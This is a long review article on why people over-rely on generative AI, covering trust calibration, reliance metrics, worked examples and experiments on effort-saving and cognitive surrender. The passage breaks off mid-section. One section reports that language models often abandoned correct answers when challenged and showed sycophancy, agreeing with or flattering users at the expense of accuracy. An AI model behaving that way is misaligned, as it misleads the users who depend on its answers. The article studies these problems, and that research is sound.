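# Trust, reliance and emotion in work with generative AI: why people over-rely and how interface design changes it

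## Trust, reliance and over-reliance: the basic ideas

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or plans on request. Most people use it through a chatbot, which answers in conversation, or an agent, which carries out a task over many steps. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The output is often good but sometimes wrong, so users have to decide each time whether to accept, check or reject it. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) investigate how people make that decision, why they accept wrong output, and how a system's design makes that mistake more or less likely.

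*Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, gives an invented example in which a user asks a language model to name an accomplished Canadian singer and the model answers Johnny Cash. Cash was American, but the answer otherwise looks right because he was an accomplished singer and the model gives his name immediately and without hedging. Suppose the user is writing a pub quiz and copies the name in.

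### Trust and reliance

The quiz-writer's expectation that the model would help is trust, which is an attitude, and copying its answer is reliance, which is a behaviour. The two usually go together, but a quiz-writer who trusts the model may still look the name up because prize money is at stake, and one who doubts it may copy the name anyway because the quiz starts in ten minutes.

The usual distinction between trust and reliance comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that researchers still cite for its definition of trust. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability; the agent may be a person or a machine. Earlier authors had used the word variously for an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, and the state of being at risk. Lee and See separated these meanings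 using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the effort of switching the machine on, and confidence in doing the job unaided can all affect whether a person who trusts a machine relies on it. Designers therefore can't tell how people will use a system's answers just by asking how much they trust it.

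People can rely on a system too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, or handing over a task that the system cannot do well enough. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
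| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

By this standard the quiz-writer over-relied. It is harder to say whether the quiz-writer also acted unreasonably. Passi and colleagues use a distinction from Fok and Weld between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by the person's strategy. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on a task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who accepts the AI's answer is behaving sensibly, even on the one occasion in 100,000 when the answer is wrong. Under an outcome-graded definition, like the one in the table, that occasion is a failure. Under a strategy-graded definition, reliance is appropriate whenever the AI could be expected beforehand to do better than the person. Most experiments grade outcomes, which is simpler when the experimenter already knows the right answers, but the resulting count of accepted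 errors doesn't separate careless users from those who relied on the AI sensibly and were unlucky.

### What earlier automation taught

People misjudged machines long before chatbots. In 1983 the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper on industrial control that has shaped the field. It describes how engineers automate most of a job and leave the operator with the parts they could not automate. The operator then gets less practice, spends the day on the tiring task of watching a machine that mostly works, and has to step in at the rare moments when the work is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that such an operator needs more training than before.

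Lee and See begin with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They compare this with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Earlier researchers called the first error misuse and the second disuse.

Two terms describe how misuse comes about. Complacency is a failure to monitor the machine because the person assumes it is working. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. A quiz-writer who never looks Cash up is complacent. One who reads in an encyclopaedia that Cash was born in Arkansas, but still keeps him in the quiz as a Canadian, shows automation bias. The difference matters to designers because placing a source beside the answer might help a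 complacent user but not a biased one.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error to over-reliance. People reject an algorithm that performs better than they do, often after seeing it make a mistake. Any attempt to reduce over-reliance risks increasing algorithm aversion. A warning alarming enough to make users reject all of a system's output would eliminate over-reliance, but it would also make the system useless.

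Designers therefore want users to trust a system the right amount and in the right places. Trust calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how reliable it is on the task at hand. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability. A user who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Someone with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph but distrust its arithmetic. With high temporal specificity, they would also revise both opinions when conditions changed. A user can be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about each separate function.

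Lee and See name three bases of trust: performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be volatile. They also held that trust involves feeling as well as reasoning, and later researchers accordingly separate cognitive trust, which follows from judged competence and reliability, from affective trust, which follows from warmth, safety or attachment. A chatbot user has some evidence of performance, from past answers, but very little of process, since a fluent reply shows almost nothing about how the model produced it.

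### What generative AI changes

An autopilot or a smoke alarm has a narrow job, and its operator can say what a failure would look like. A language model can be given almost any task, and its output may be an essay, a travel itinerary or 300 lines of code. Passi and colleagues observe that most research on reliance assumes that somebody knows the right answer and that each output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. But a travel itinerary has no single right answer, and it can be mostly sound yet include a museum that is closed. Microsoft's guidance for product builders therefore extends over-reliance to cover incomplete output as well as incorrect output. Omissions are harder to notice than errors because there is nothing on the page to question.

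Open-ended output also takes more effort to check. Reading a drafted email carefully takes far longer than glancing at an autocomplete suggestion, and Passi and colleagues report that users often judge accuracy by fluency, length and speed instead. These cues are of some use with a human author, since people who know little about a subject usually write about it haltingly, but a language model's prose is about as smooth when the content is wrong. The model can also answer the same request differently the next time, so a user who has checked one answer still needs to check the next.

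Users can also discuss an answer with the system that gave it, and to many it must seem natural to check a doubtful reply by asking, "Are you sure?" Passi and colleagues illustrate the problem with another made-up exchange, in which a model correctly locates the Taj Mahal but, when challenged, apologises and says it is in Australia. The research behind the example found that models often changed their answers when challenged, and that confident wording in a user's question could make the reply less accurate. It also documented sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. These findings concern models from 2023 and earlier, so the rates will have changed, but a second opinion from the same source, in a conversation the user is steering, is still not an independent check. Lee and See had already noted that people respond socially to technology,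 even to machines that could not hold a conversation.

### How reliable the systems are now

A model's accuracy varies sharply between tasks that look alike. Researchers call this the jagged frontier. Models can do some very difficult tasks but fail at some trivial ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google released in November 2026, tests models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

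The team wrote new seed questions and kept only those that were simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to answer each seed question incorrectly at least once in four attempts. The final prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The ordinary score is the share of prompts that a model answers correctly on a single try. A family counts toward the strict score only if the model answers all four variants correctly in all four attempts, which means 16 correct answers out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

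The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict measure, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. All five leaders reached 100% on a looser score that requires only one success in repeated attempts, so their drop on the strict measure reflects inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). The leaders did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in a few families. Much of this clustering is visual. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and found that longer reasoning helped far less there than on text. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudged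 positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 short questions that range from reading text in images to tracking objects, also found consistent weaknesses in models that do well on college-level problems.

The test shows that the strongest systems of late 2026 still make mistakes, and that they make them where users are least likely to look. Models probably do better on the ordinary easy questions of everyday use than these figures suggest, because the test consists of questions that some model had failed. People also make mistakes on the test. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models.

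### Why rare errors get through

If a system is right 97% of the time on some type of question, a user who checks every answer will confirm about 32 correct ones for each mistake found. Few people keep that up, and the work resembles that of Bainbridge's operators. Trying the system out first doesn't help much either. If errors are independent, someone who tests it on 20 questions has a 54% chance of seeing no errors and coming away with the mistaken impression that it makes none. Rojas points out that small error rates also compound when an agent works through many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, a task of 23 independent steps goes wrong more often than not.

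Users could manage rare errors if the errors followed a rule they could learn. Drivers know that a camera fails in fog, so they take over in fog. A language model's errors don't follow the obvious rule that hard questions are risky and easy ones safe, as the mugs and the neon sign show. A correct answer to one question is weaker evidence than it seems that the model will answer a similar question correctly. In Lee and See's terms, users would need trust of very high functional specificity, and ordinary experience does not give them the evidence to build it.

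So people save effort, and much of the time they are right to. Handing part of a mental task to a tool while still judging the result is called cognitive offloading, and anyone who uses a calculator does it. The danger is that people also stop judging the result, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. An observer may be unable to distinguish the two for weeks, because in both cases people accept the tool's correct answers. The difference shows only when the tool is occasionally wrong, and someone who is still judging the result can catch the error.

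### The order of the work

Microsoft tells builders in its guidance that reducing over-reliance "isn't a solved problem". In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) derived three design goals from the barriers they had seen in studies of users. In *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework*, Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil (2025) turned the result into a procedure for product teams, who establish what over-reliance looks like in their product, choose design goals and strategies to meet them, and then evaluate with users.

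A team has to measure reliance first, and knowing only how often users accept the output is not enough to distinguish over-reliance from justified reliance. The team then needs to find the cause, because the remedy depends on it. Users who accept errors to save effort may need easier ways to check the output, while a confidence score may not help users who accept errors because they like a friendly chatbot. It makes little sense to change the interface before taking these two steps. The team might then change what appears beside an answer, or give users feedback on when the AI was right. It might also add cognitive forcing, a step that makes users think before they can see or accept the AI's answer, or move to shared control, in which user and AI can both steer, change or stop the work.

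Finally, teams need to test their measures against over-reliance, because Passi and colleagues warn that such measures can backfire and increase it. The test also needs a standard of success, such as augmentation or synergy. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than whichever of the two is better alone. A product can achieve augmentation even when its users would have done better by accepting the AI's answers unchanged.

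## Measuring whether people rely too much

Users sometimes accept an AI answer that they would have given anyway, so counting accepted answers isn't enough to measure reliance. Researchers also have to know what the user would have answered alone, which they usually find out by asking before they show the AI's answer.

### Answer, advice, answer

The standard procedure comes from research on human advice, in which a person makes a decision, hears from an adviser, and decides again. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used it with 200 people and a set of hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half fakes written by paid workers. Participants read a review, called it genuine or fake, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict and gave their answer and confidence rating again. Each person judged 16 reviews and earned a small bonus for every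 correct answer, but got no feedback during the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them had participants decide both before and after seeing the AI's advice.

The first answer shows where the AI could have made a difference. If the user and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and there are four possible results.

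| User's first answer | AI's answer | User's final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

This definition of over-reliance is narrower than the general one. If a quiz-writer already believed that Johnny Cash was Canadian and a chatbot agreed, the quiz-writer would also accept a wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the answer.

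The agreement rate, which is the share of final answers that match the AI's, doesn't account for what people answered before seeing the AI's advice. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) compared four studies in which more than 300 clinicians made diagnoses before and after seeing AI advice. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI on 71% of decisions, and seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on 72%. Despite these similar agreement rates, the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases, compared with 19% for the orthopaedists.

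Most of the radiologists' agreement with the AI can be explained by both usually being right. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no cases without any influence. Campagner and colleagues therefore calculate an influence index, which is the rise in agreement with the AI between first and final answers, corrected for chance. It was zero for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists. The groups were small and none of the systems was generative, but the same problem with agreement rates arises with any adviser that is often right.

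Schemmer and colleagues replace the agreement rate with two separate rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the user switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the user kept a correct answer ÷ all cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong.

A user who always chose correctly would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In the hotel experiment, half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most affected the AI's answer. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlights therefore seem to have reduced under-reliance without clearly increasing over-reliance, although the evidence for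 the reduction was borderline (p = 0.05).

Even with highlights, people rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them, which is understandable given that the AI was right on only 8 of the 16 reviews. The underlying model was right 86% of the time, but the researchers deliberately picked reviews that included many of its errors. They had little choice, because a short test of a very accurate system may contain no errors, and over-reliance can't be measured without them. But participants in such a test see much less accurate advice than the real system would give, and may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

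Even with extra errors, the rates are based on few cases. Participants were right slightly more than half the time on their own, so each person's relative self-reliance came from only about four reviews. Campagner and colleagues criticise both rates for using so few cases, which widens the margins of error.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice might also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because it makes people think first. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, Fogliato's team compared people who answered first with people who saw the AI's prediction straight away, and found no clear difference in accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring, but chatbot users normally ask a question without writing down their own answer first, so the procedure may still understate everyday over-reliance.

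### A worked example

In this invented example, a team tests two interfaces on the same 100 yes-or-no tasks. Before the user sees any advice, the user and the AI are both right on 50 tasks, only the AI is right on 30, only the user is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. The AI alone would score 80 and the user alone 60. Assume that users keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it. A user who picked the right answer every time the two disagreed would then score 90, missing only the 10 tasks where both were wrong.

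| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| User wrong, AI right: user switches | 24 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| User right, AI wrong: user keeps own answer | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 70% |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 90 | 81 |
| Correct final answers | 78 | 75 |

B lowers over-reliance compared with A, but it also lowers accuracy. B's users gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 3 times, compared with 6 times for A, but they rejected 12 correct answers from the AI, compared with 6 for A. A team that looked only at over-reliance would therefore choose the less accurate interface. Both interfaces achieve augmentation, since users score higher than the 60 they would score alone. Neither achieves synergy, because neither beats the 80 that users would score by accepting every AI answer.

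Compared with A, B prevents three cases of over-reliance and causes six more of under-reliance, so it would still be the better product if a case of over-reliance does more than twice as much harm as a case of under-reliance. Accuracy counts the two errors equally. Schemmer and colleagues argue that they differ ethically, because a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of an AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have been wrong anyway.

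The same trade-off occurs in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had relative AI reliance 0.3% to 32.9% higher than those who saw explanations without examples. Their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of participants who saw no explanation. These ranges are too wide to establish the size of the effect, but the two rates moved in opposite directions, so reporting only one would have hidden either the benefit or the harm of the examples.

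### Relying at the wrong rate or in the wrong places

Two rates are more informative than one, but they don't show what to fix. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count the errors in such experiments often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance.

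Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They consider only the tasks where the user's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of those tasks where the user goes with the AI. They then compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

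In the invented example, the user and the AI disagree on 40 tasks, and the AI is right on 30 of them. A perfect chooser would follow the AI 30 times. Users of Interface A also follow it 30 times (24 rightly and 6 wrongly), so their reliance level is right. But they score 78 instead of 90, and they lose all 12 points by choosing the wrong tasks on which to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss.

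Users of Interface B follow the AI only 21 times. If they chose those occasions perfectly, they would get those 21 tasks right, plus the 10 on which only the user was right and the 50 on which both were, for a score of 81. This is 9 points below the ideal score of 90, and those 9 points are reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too seldom. B's users actually score 75, and the 6 points between 81 and 75 are discrimination loss. To compare different experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the ideal score and the score of the better of the two working alone, which is 10 points here.

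The two interfaces therefore need different remedies. Users of interface A already follow the AI the right number of times, so general advice to be more sceptical would not help them. They need help spotting which answers are wrong. Users of interface B are better at spotting wrong answers, and would gain most by accepting more of the AI's answers.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and found that people's ability to tell correct AI advice from wrong advice mattered a great deal. In one experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations didn't improve results because the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but found that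 this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise describe people as often unable to tell correct advice from wrong advice, even with explanations.

A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. If most of the advice is correct, following advice more often can be enough to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved the overall score. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without, but they overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without). The effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between correct and wrong advice, so the experiment gives no evidence that explanations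 helped people tell the two apart.

Whether people rely too much also depends on the ideal they are compared with. In the invented example, the ideal score of 90 is possible only if something visible in each task shows whether the user or the AI is right. If nothing did, the best policy would be to follow the AI on all 40 disagreements and score 80, and users of both interfaces would be relying too little. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating every outcome as knowable from the case, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper limit, though they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

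### When there is no single right answer

All these measures need a question with a known answer and a clear moment when the user accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why conversations with chatbots often have neither. A conversation may run for many turns, and an early suggestion can shape what the user asks later. The user may also accept only part of a reply, for example by agreeing with the chatbot's argument for an option and then choosing a different one.

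Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining over-reliance as relying on the model and failing to reach one's goal. This suits travel plans and career advice better than counting correct answers does. But sound advice can turn out badly through bad luck, and this measure would count that as over-reliance. The outcome may also take weeks to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest measuring how much of the model's text ends up in users' work and whether users check what they read.

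Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried the text measure with 47 writers. Each read a short story by O. Henry and completed two tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer in the analytical task and a bullet-point outline in the creative task. Welzel and Vincent then compared each text with the suggestion on shared words, grammatical structure, meaning, and the positive or negative tone of the sentences.

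They also compared the unaided texts with the suggestion, which those writers had never seen. This baseline is as important as the first answer in the standard procedure. For similarity of meaning, where 1 is the maximum, aided texts scored 0.676 and unaided texts 0.642, a difference that could have been chance. The unaided score was high because everybody was writing about the same story, so the aided score alone doesn't show heavy borrowing. Shared vocabulary rose from 0.093 without aid to 0.108 with it, and the match in tone rose from 0.040 to 0.092. These increases came mainly from the analytical task. In the creative task, only tone moved clearly towards the suggestion.

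Of the 47 writers, 37 said they had used the suggestion, more often for direction than for wording. The similarity scores probably understate the AI's influence, because a writer can take an argument from an AI and put it into different words. The study also can't show whether complete answers lead to more borrowing than outlines, because the type of task changed along with the type of help.

A bigger limit is that borrowing isn't necessarily over-reliance. Welzel and Vincent had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so writers who used them were adopting sound material, which is why the researchers call what they measured "adoption". They also built an editor that shows writers their similarity scores as they type, and tried it with four students. One tried to lower the scores, while another concluded that there was room to use the AI more. Both reactions are reasonable, since the score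 doesn't indicate how much borrowing is too much.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, came closer to measuring over-reliance by planting errors in a chatbot's answers. They asked 77 people to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, included 11 errors in its account of the article, and supplied 20 false travel details, such as incorrect admission prices. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared how well people did with and without the chatbot.

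A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste. The team cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups that went with high or low over-reliance. They found five patterns:

- **Copying.** In the trip task, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted.
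- **Reading the task.** Some people began the summary or the trip by reading the task page before they turned to the chatbot. This never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance.
- **Going back to the answer.** In the ranking task, people with high over-reliance returned to the chatbot's list for each item. Others read it once and then did the ranking themselves.
- **Coarse editing.** When summarising the article, people with high over-reliance moved large blocks of text, while those with low over-reliance changed particular words and phrases.
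- **Doubting, then giving in.** Nine people in the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot about its answer, and accepted it anyway. One reported that "it convinced me".

The last pattern is the most useful warning for anyone who builds such a measure. Follow-up questions look like checking, so a simple count of them would have classed these users as careful. But they were questioning the AI that had made the error, and Liu and colleagues had instructed it to defend its mistakes.

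The patterns are correlations, and each appeared in only one or two of the three tasks. Hurried copying may reflect the 15-minute limit as much as misplaced trust. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that their pay might fall if they didn't take the work seriously. For the summary and the trip, the score counts only the errors that people kept, so someone who rejected good suggestions along with the bad would score as well as someone who rejected only the bad ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that software could detect these patterns and intervene, but they acknowledge that they have too little data to predict who is over-relying. For now, the patterns can help a team decide which recordings to examine.

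### What a trust questionnaire can show

Questionnaires are much easier to run than any of these methods. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale. The answers were consistent with one another, so the questions probably measured a single attitude. Relative AI reliance rose by nine percentage points when words were highlighted, but average trust barely changed, from 4.45 without the highlights to 4.40 with them. A study that used only the questionnaire would have missed the change in reliance.

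Trust is somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher trust scores followed the AI's advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Those with lower scores also made somewhat more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A trust questionnaire can therefore help a team understand why some users check and others don't, or notice that a new design has changed how people feel about the product.

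A trust questionnaire cannot show whether people accept the right answers. Participants usually rate the whole system once, after they finish, while appropriate reliance depends on judging each answer separately. A change in the trust score also may not carry over to behaviour. When people used PaperTrail, an interface that shows evidence for an AI's claims, their trust fell but their reliance did not.

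### What a sound test must record

A team that wants to know whether its users rely too much should record:

- the user's answer and confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and again afterwards;
- whether each AI answer was right, and how the error rate in the test compares with that in real use;
- relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately, with the number of cases behind each;
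- how the user and the AI each score alone, and how much harm each kind of error does;
- in open-ended work, which planted errors survived, which good suggestions the user discarded, and how closely unaided work resembles the AI's;
- what users did to check an answer, and whether they consulted anything other than the AI;
- trust, as a separate result.

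## Finding the cause: effort, confidence and mental shortcuts

A reliance test can show that users accept wrong answers, but not why. The quiz-writer who copied down Johnny Cash's name may have decided that looking him up wasn't worth the trouble, or may have stopped thinking once a plausible name appeared and never considered looking it up. The name may also have seemed so familiar that the quiz-writer felt sure they had known all along that Cash was Canadian. Researchers have developed each of these explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

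| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| People save effort when checking costs more than it returns | Over-reliance rises when checking gets harder and falls when mistakes cost more |
| People stop reasoning once an answer is available | Accuracy rises and falls with the AI's accuracy, even on problems that people could have solved alone |
| People misjudge what they know and what the AI adds | People overrate their own results and the help they got, and feel sure of wrong answers |

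More than one explanation can apply to the same person. A team still needs to know which matters most for its users, because a quicker way to check answers helps only people who consider checking.

### Saving effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose to over-rely on AI, often without noticing. Some other researchers have treated over-reliance as a built-in weakness of human thinking. A person can solve a task alone, check the AI's answer, or simply accept it. The first two take time and effort, which people put in when being right seems worth it. This would explain why people rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

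The team tested the idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study (83.5%). To check a suggestion, participants had to trace the path, which takes longer in a bigger maze. When they saw only the suggested exit, they accepted wrong suggestions more often in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in those of 10 by 10.

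In another experiment, 114 people worked on mazes of 50 by 50 squares. They earned a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and accepted fewer wrong suggestions for the larger bonus. Over-reliance also fell when the interface made wrong paths easier to spot, which reduces the effort of checking.

The bonus result is the stronger evidence because a bigger bonus doesn't make a maze any easier, whereas people might accept more wrong exits in a bigger maze because they try to check and fail. Neither result shows how much of everyday over-reliance comes from saving effort, because Vasconcelos and colleagues removed anything known to affect trust. The interface showed no accuracy figure, referred to the system only as "the AI", and gave no feedback after the training rounds.

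### Letting the answer end the thinking

Saving effort is a decision, even if a half-conscious one, but Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people who use AI often never reach the point of deciding. They start from a common division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System 2 usually takes over when something seems doubtful or contradictory. They add System 3, the reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. In their theory, a fluent, confident answer from the AI weakens the doubt that would otherwise have triggered System 2.

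The theory classes AI use as cognitive offloading, rather than cognitive surrender, when people keep reasoning and fit the AI's result into their own thinking. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a calculator. A student who uses one still has to work out which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can take over the whole problem. Shaw and Nave also describe an extreme case, autopilot, in which people give the question to the AI before thinking about it.

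In Study 1, 359 people worked on seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification each time.

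People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. Unaided participants got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty.

The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence for the same reason that agreement rates do. The faulty answers were mistakes that people tend to make anyway, and the unaided group got more than half of the problems wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. People consulted it on only 52.8% of the problems where it was faulty. If it did not lower accuracy on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the problems where they used it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). This is still a large effect, roughly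 equivalent to turning a right answer into a wrong one in one consultation out of four.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100. Some of this increase was justified, because correct advice helped more than faulty advice hurt. Across both kinds of problem, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, compared with 46% for the unaided group. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and confidence was not clearly lower among people who happened to get more faulty answers.

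Study 2 tested whether time pressure makes people depend on the chatbot more, as Shaw and Nave expected. All 485 participants could consult it on every problem except one, which served as the unaided baseline. About half had only 30 seconds per problem. The table shows the accuracy of people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, next to all participants' accuracy on the unaided problem.

| | Unaided | Chatbot correct | Chatbot faulty |
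|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per problem | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |

The time limit lowered accuracy in every column, perhaps partly because Shaw and Nave counted unanswered problems as wrong. There is little sign that it increased reliance. People consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of problems with the limit and 53.9% without it. When they consulted it and its advice was faulty, they followed the advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. In a pooled analysis of all their experiments, Shaw and Nave found that time pressure shifted people from offloading towards surrender, but the estimate was very imprecise. Most of the fall in offloading came from people who rejected the faulty answer and then failed to find the right one.

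In Study 1, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow faulty advice, with each additional standard deviation of trust multiplying the odds by about 3.5. People who did better on a two-minute reasoning test were much less likely to follow it. Those who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at resisting its mistakes. In Study 2, only trust predicted whether people followed the advice. But participants rated their trust after the problems, so a high rating may partly reflect how much they had just used the chatbot.

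It is less certain that people had stopped reasoning, because Shaw and Nave inferred this from the outcome. When someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, the researchers counted following that answer as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. Across their experiments, 73.2% of such cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong. But a person who thought hard about the chatbot's answer and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. The experiments also included no human adviser, so they can't show whether people surrender more to a chatbot than to a confident friend.

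### Giving up "I don't know"

If people stop thinking once an answer is available, they should also be less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

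In Study 1a, people queried the model live, and it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. Study 1b avoided this problem by showing people wrong answers the model had given earlier. "I don't know" responses, including blanks, fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

In the next three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In Study 3, they were reminded of these stakes at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

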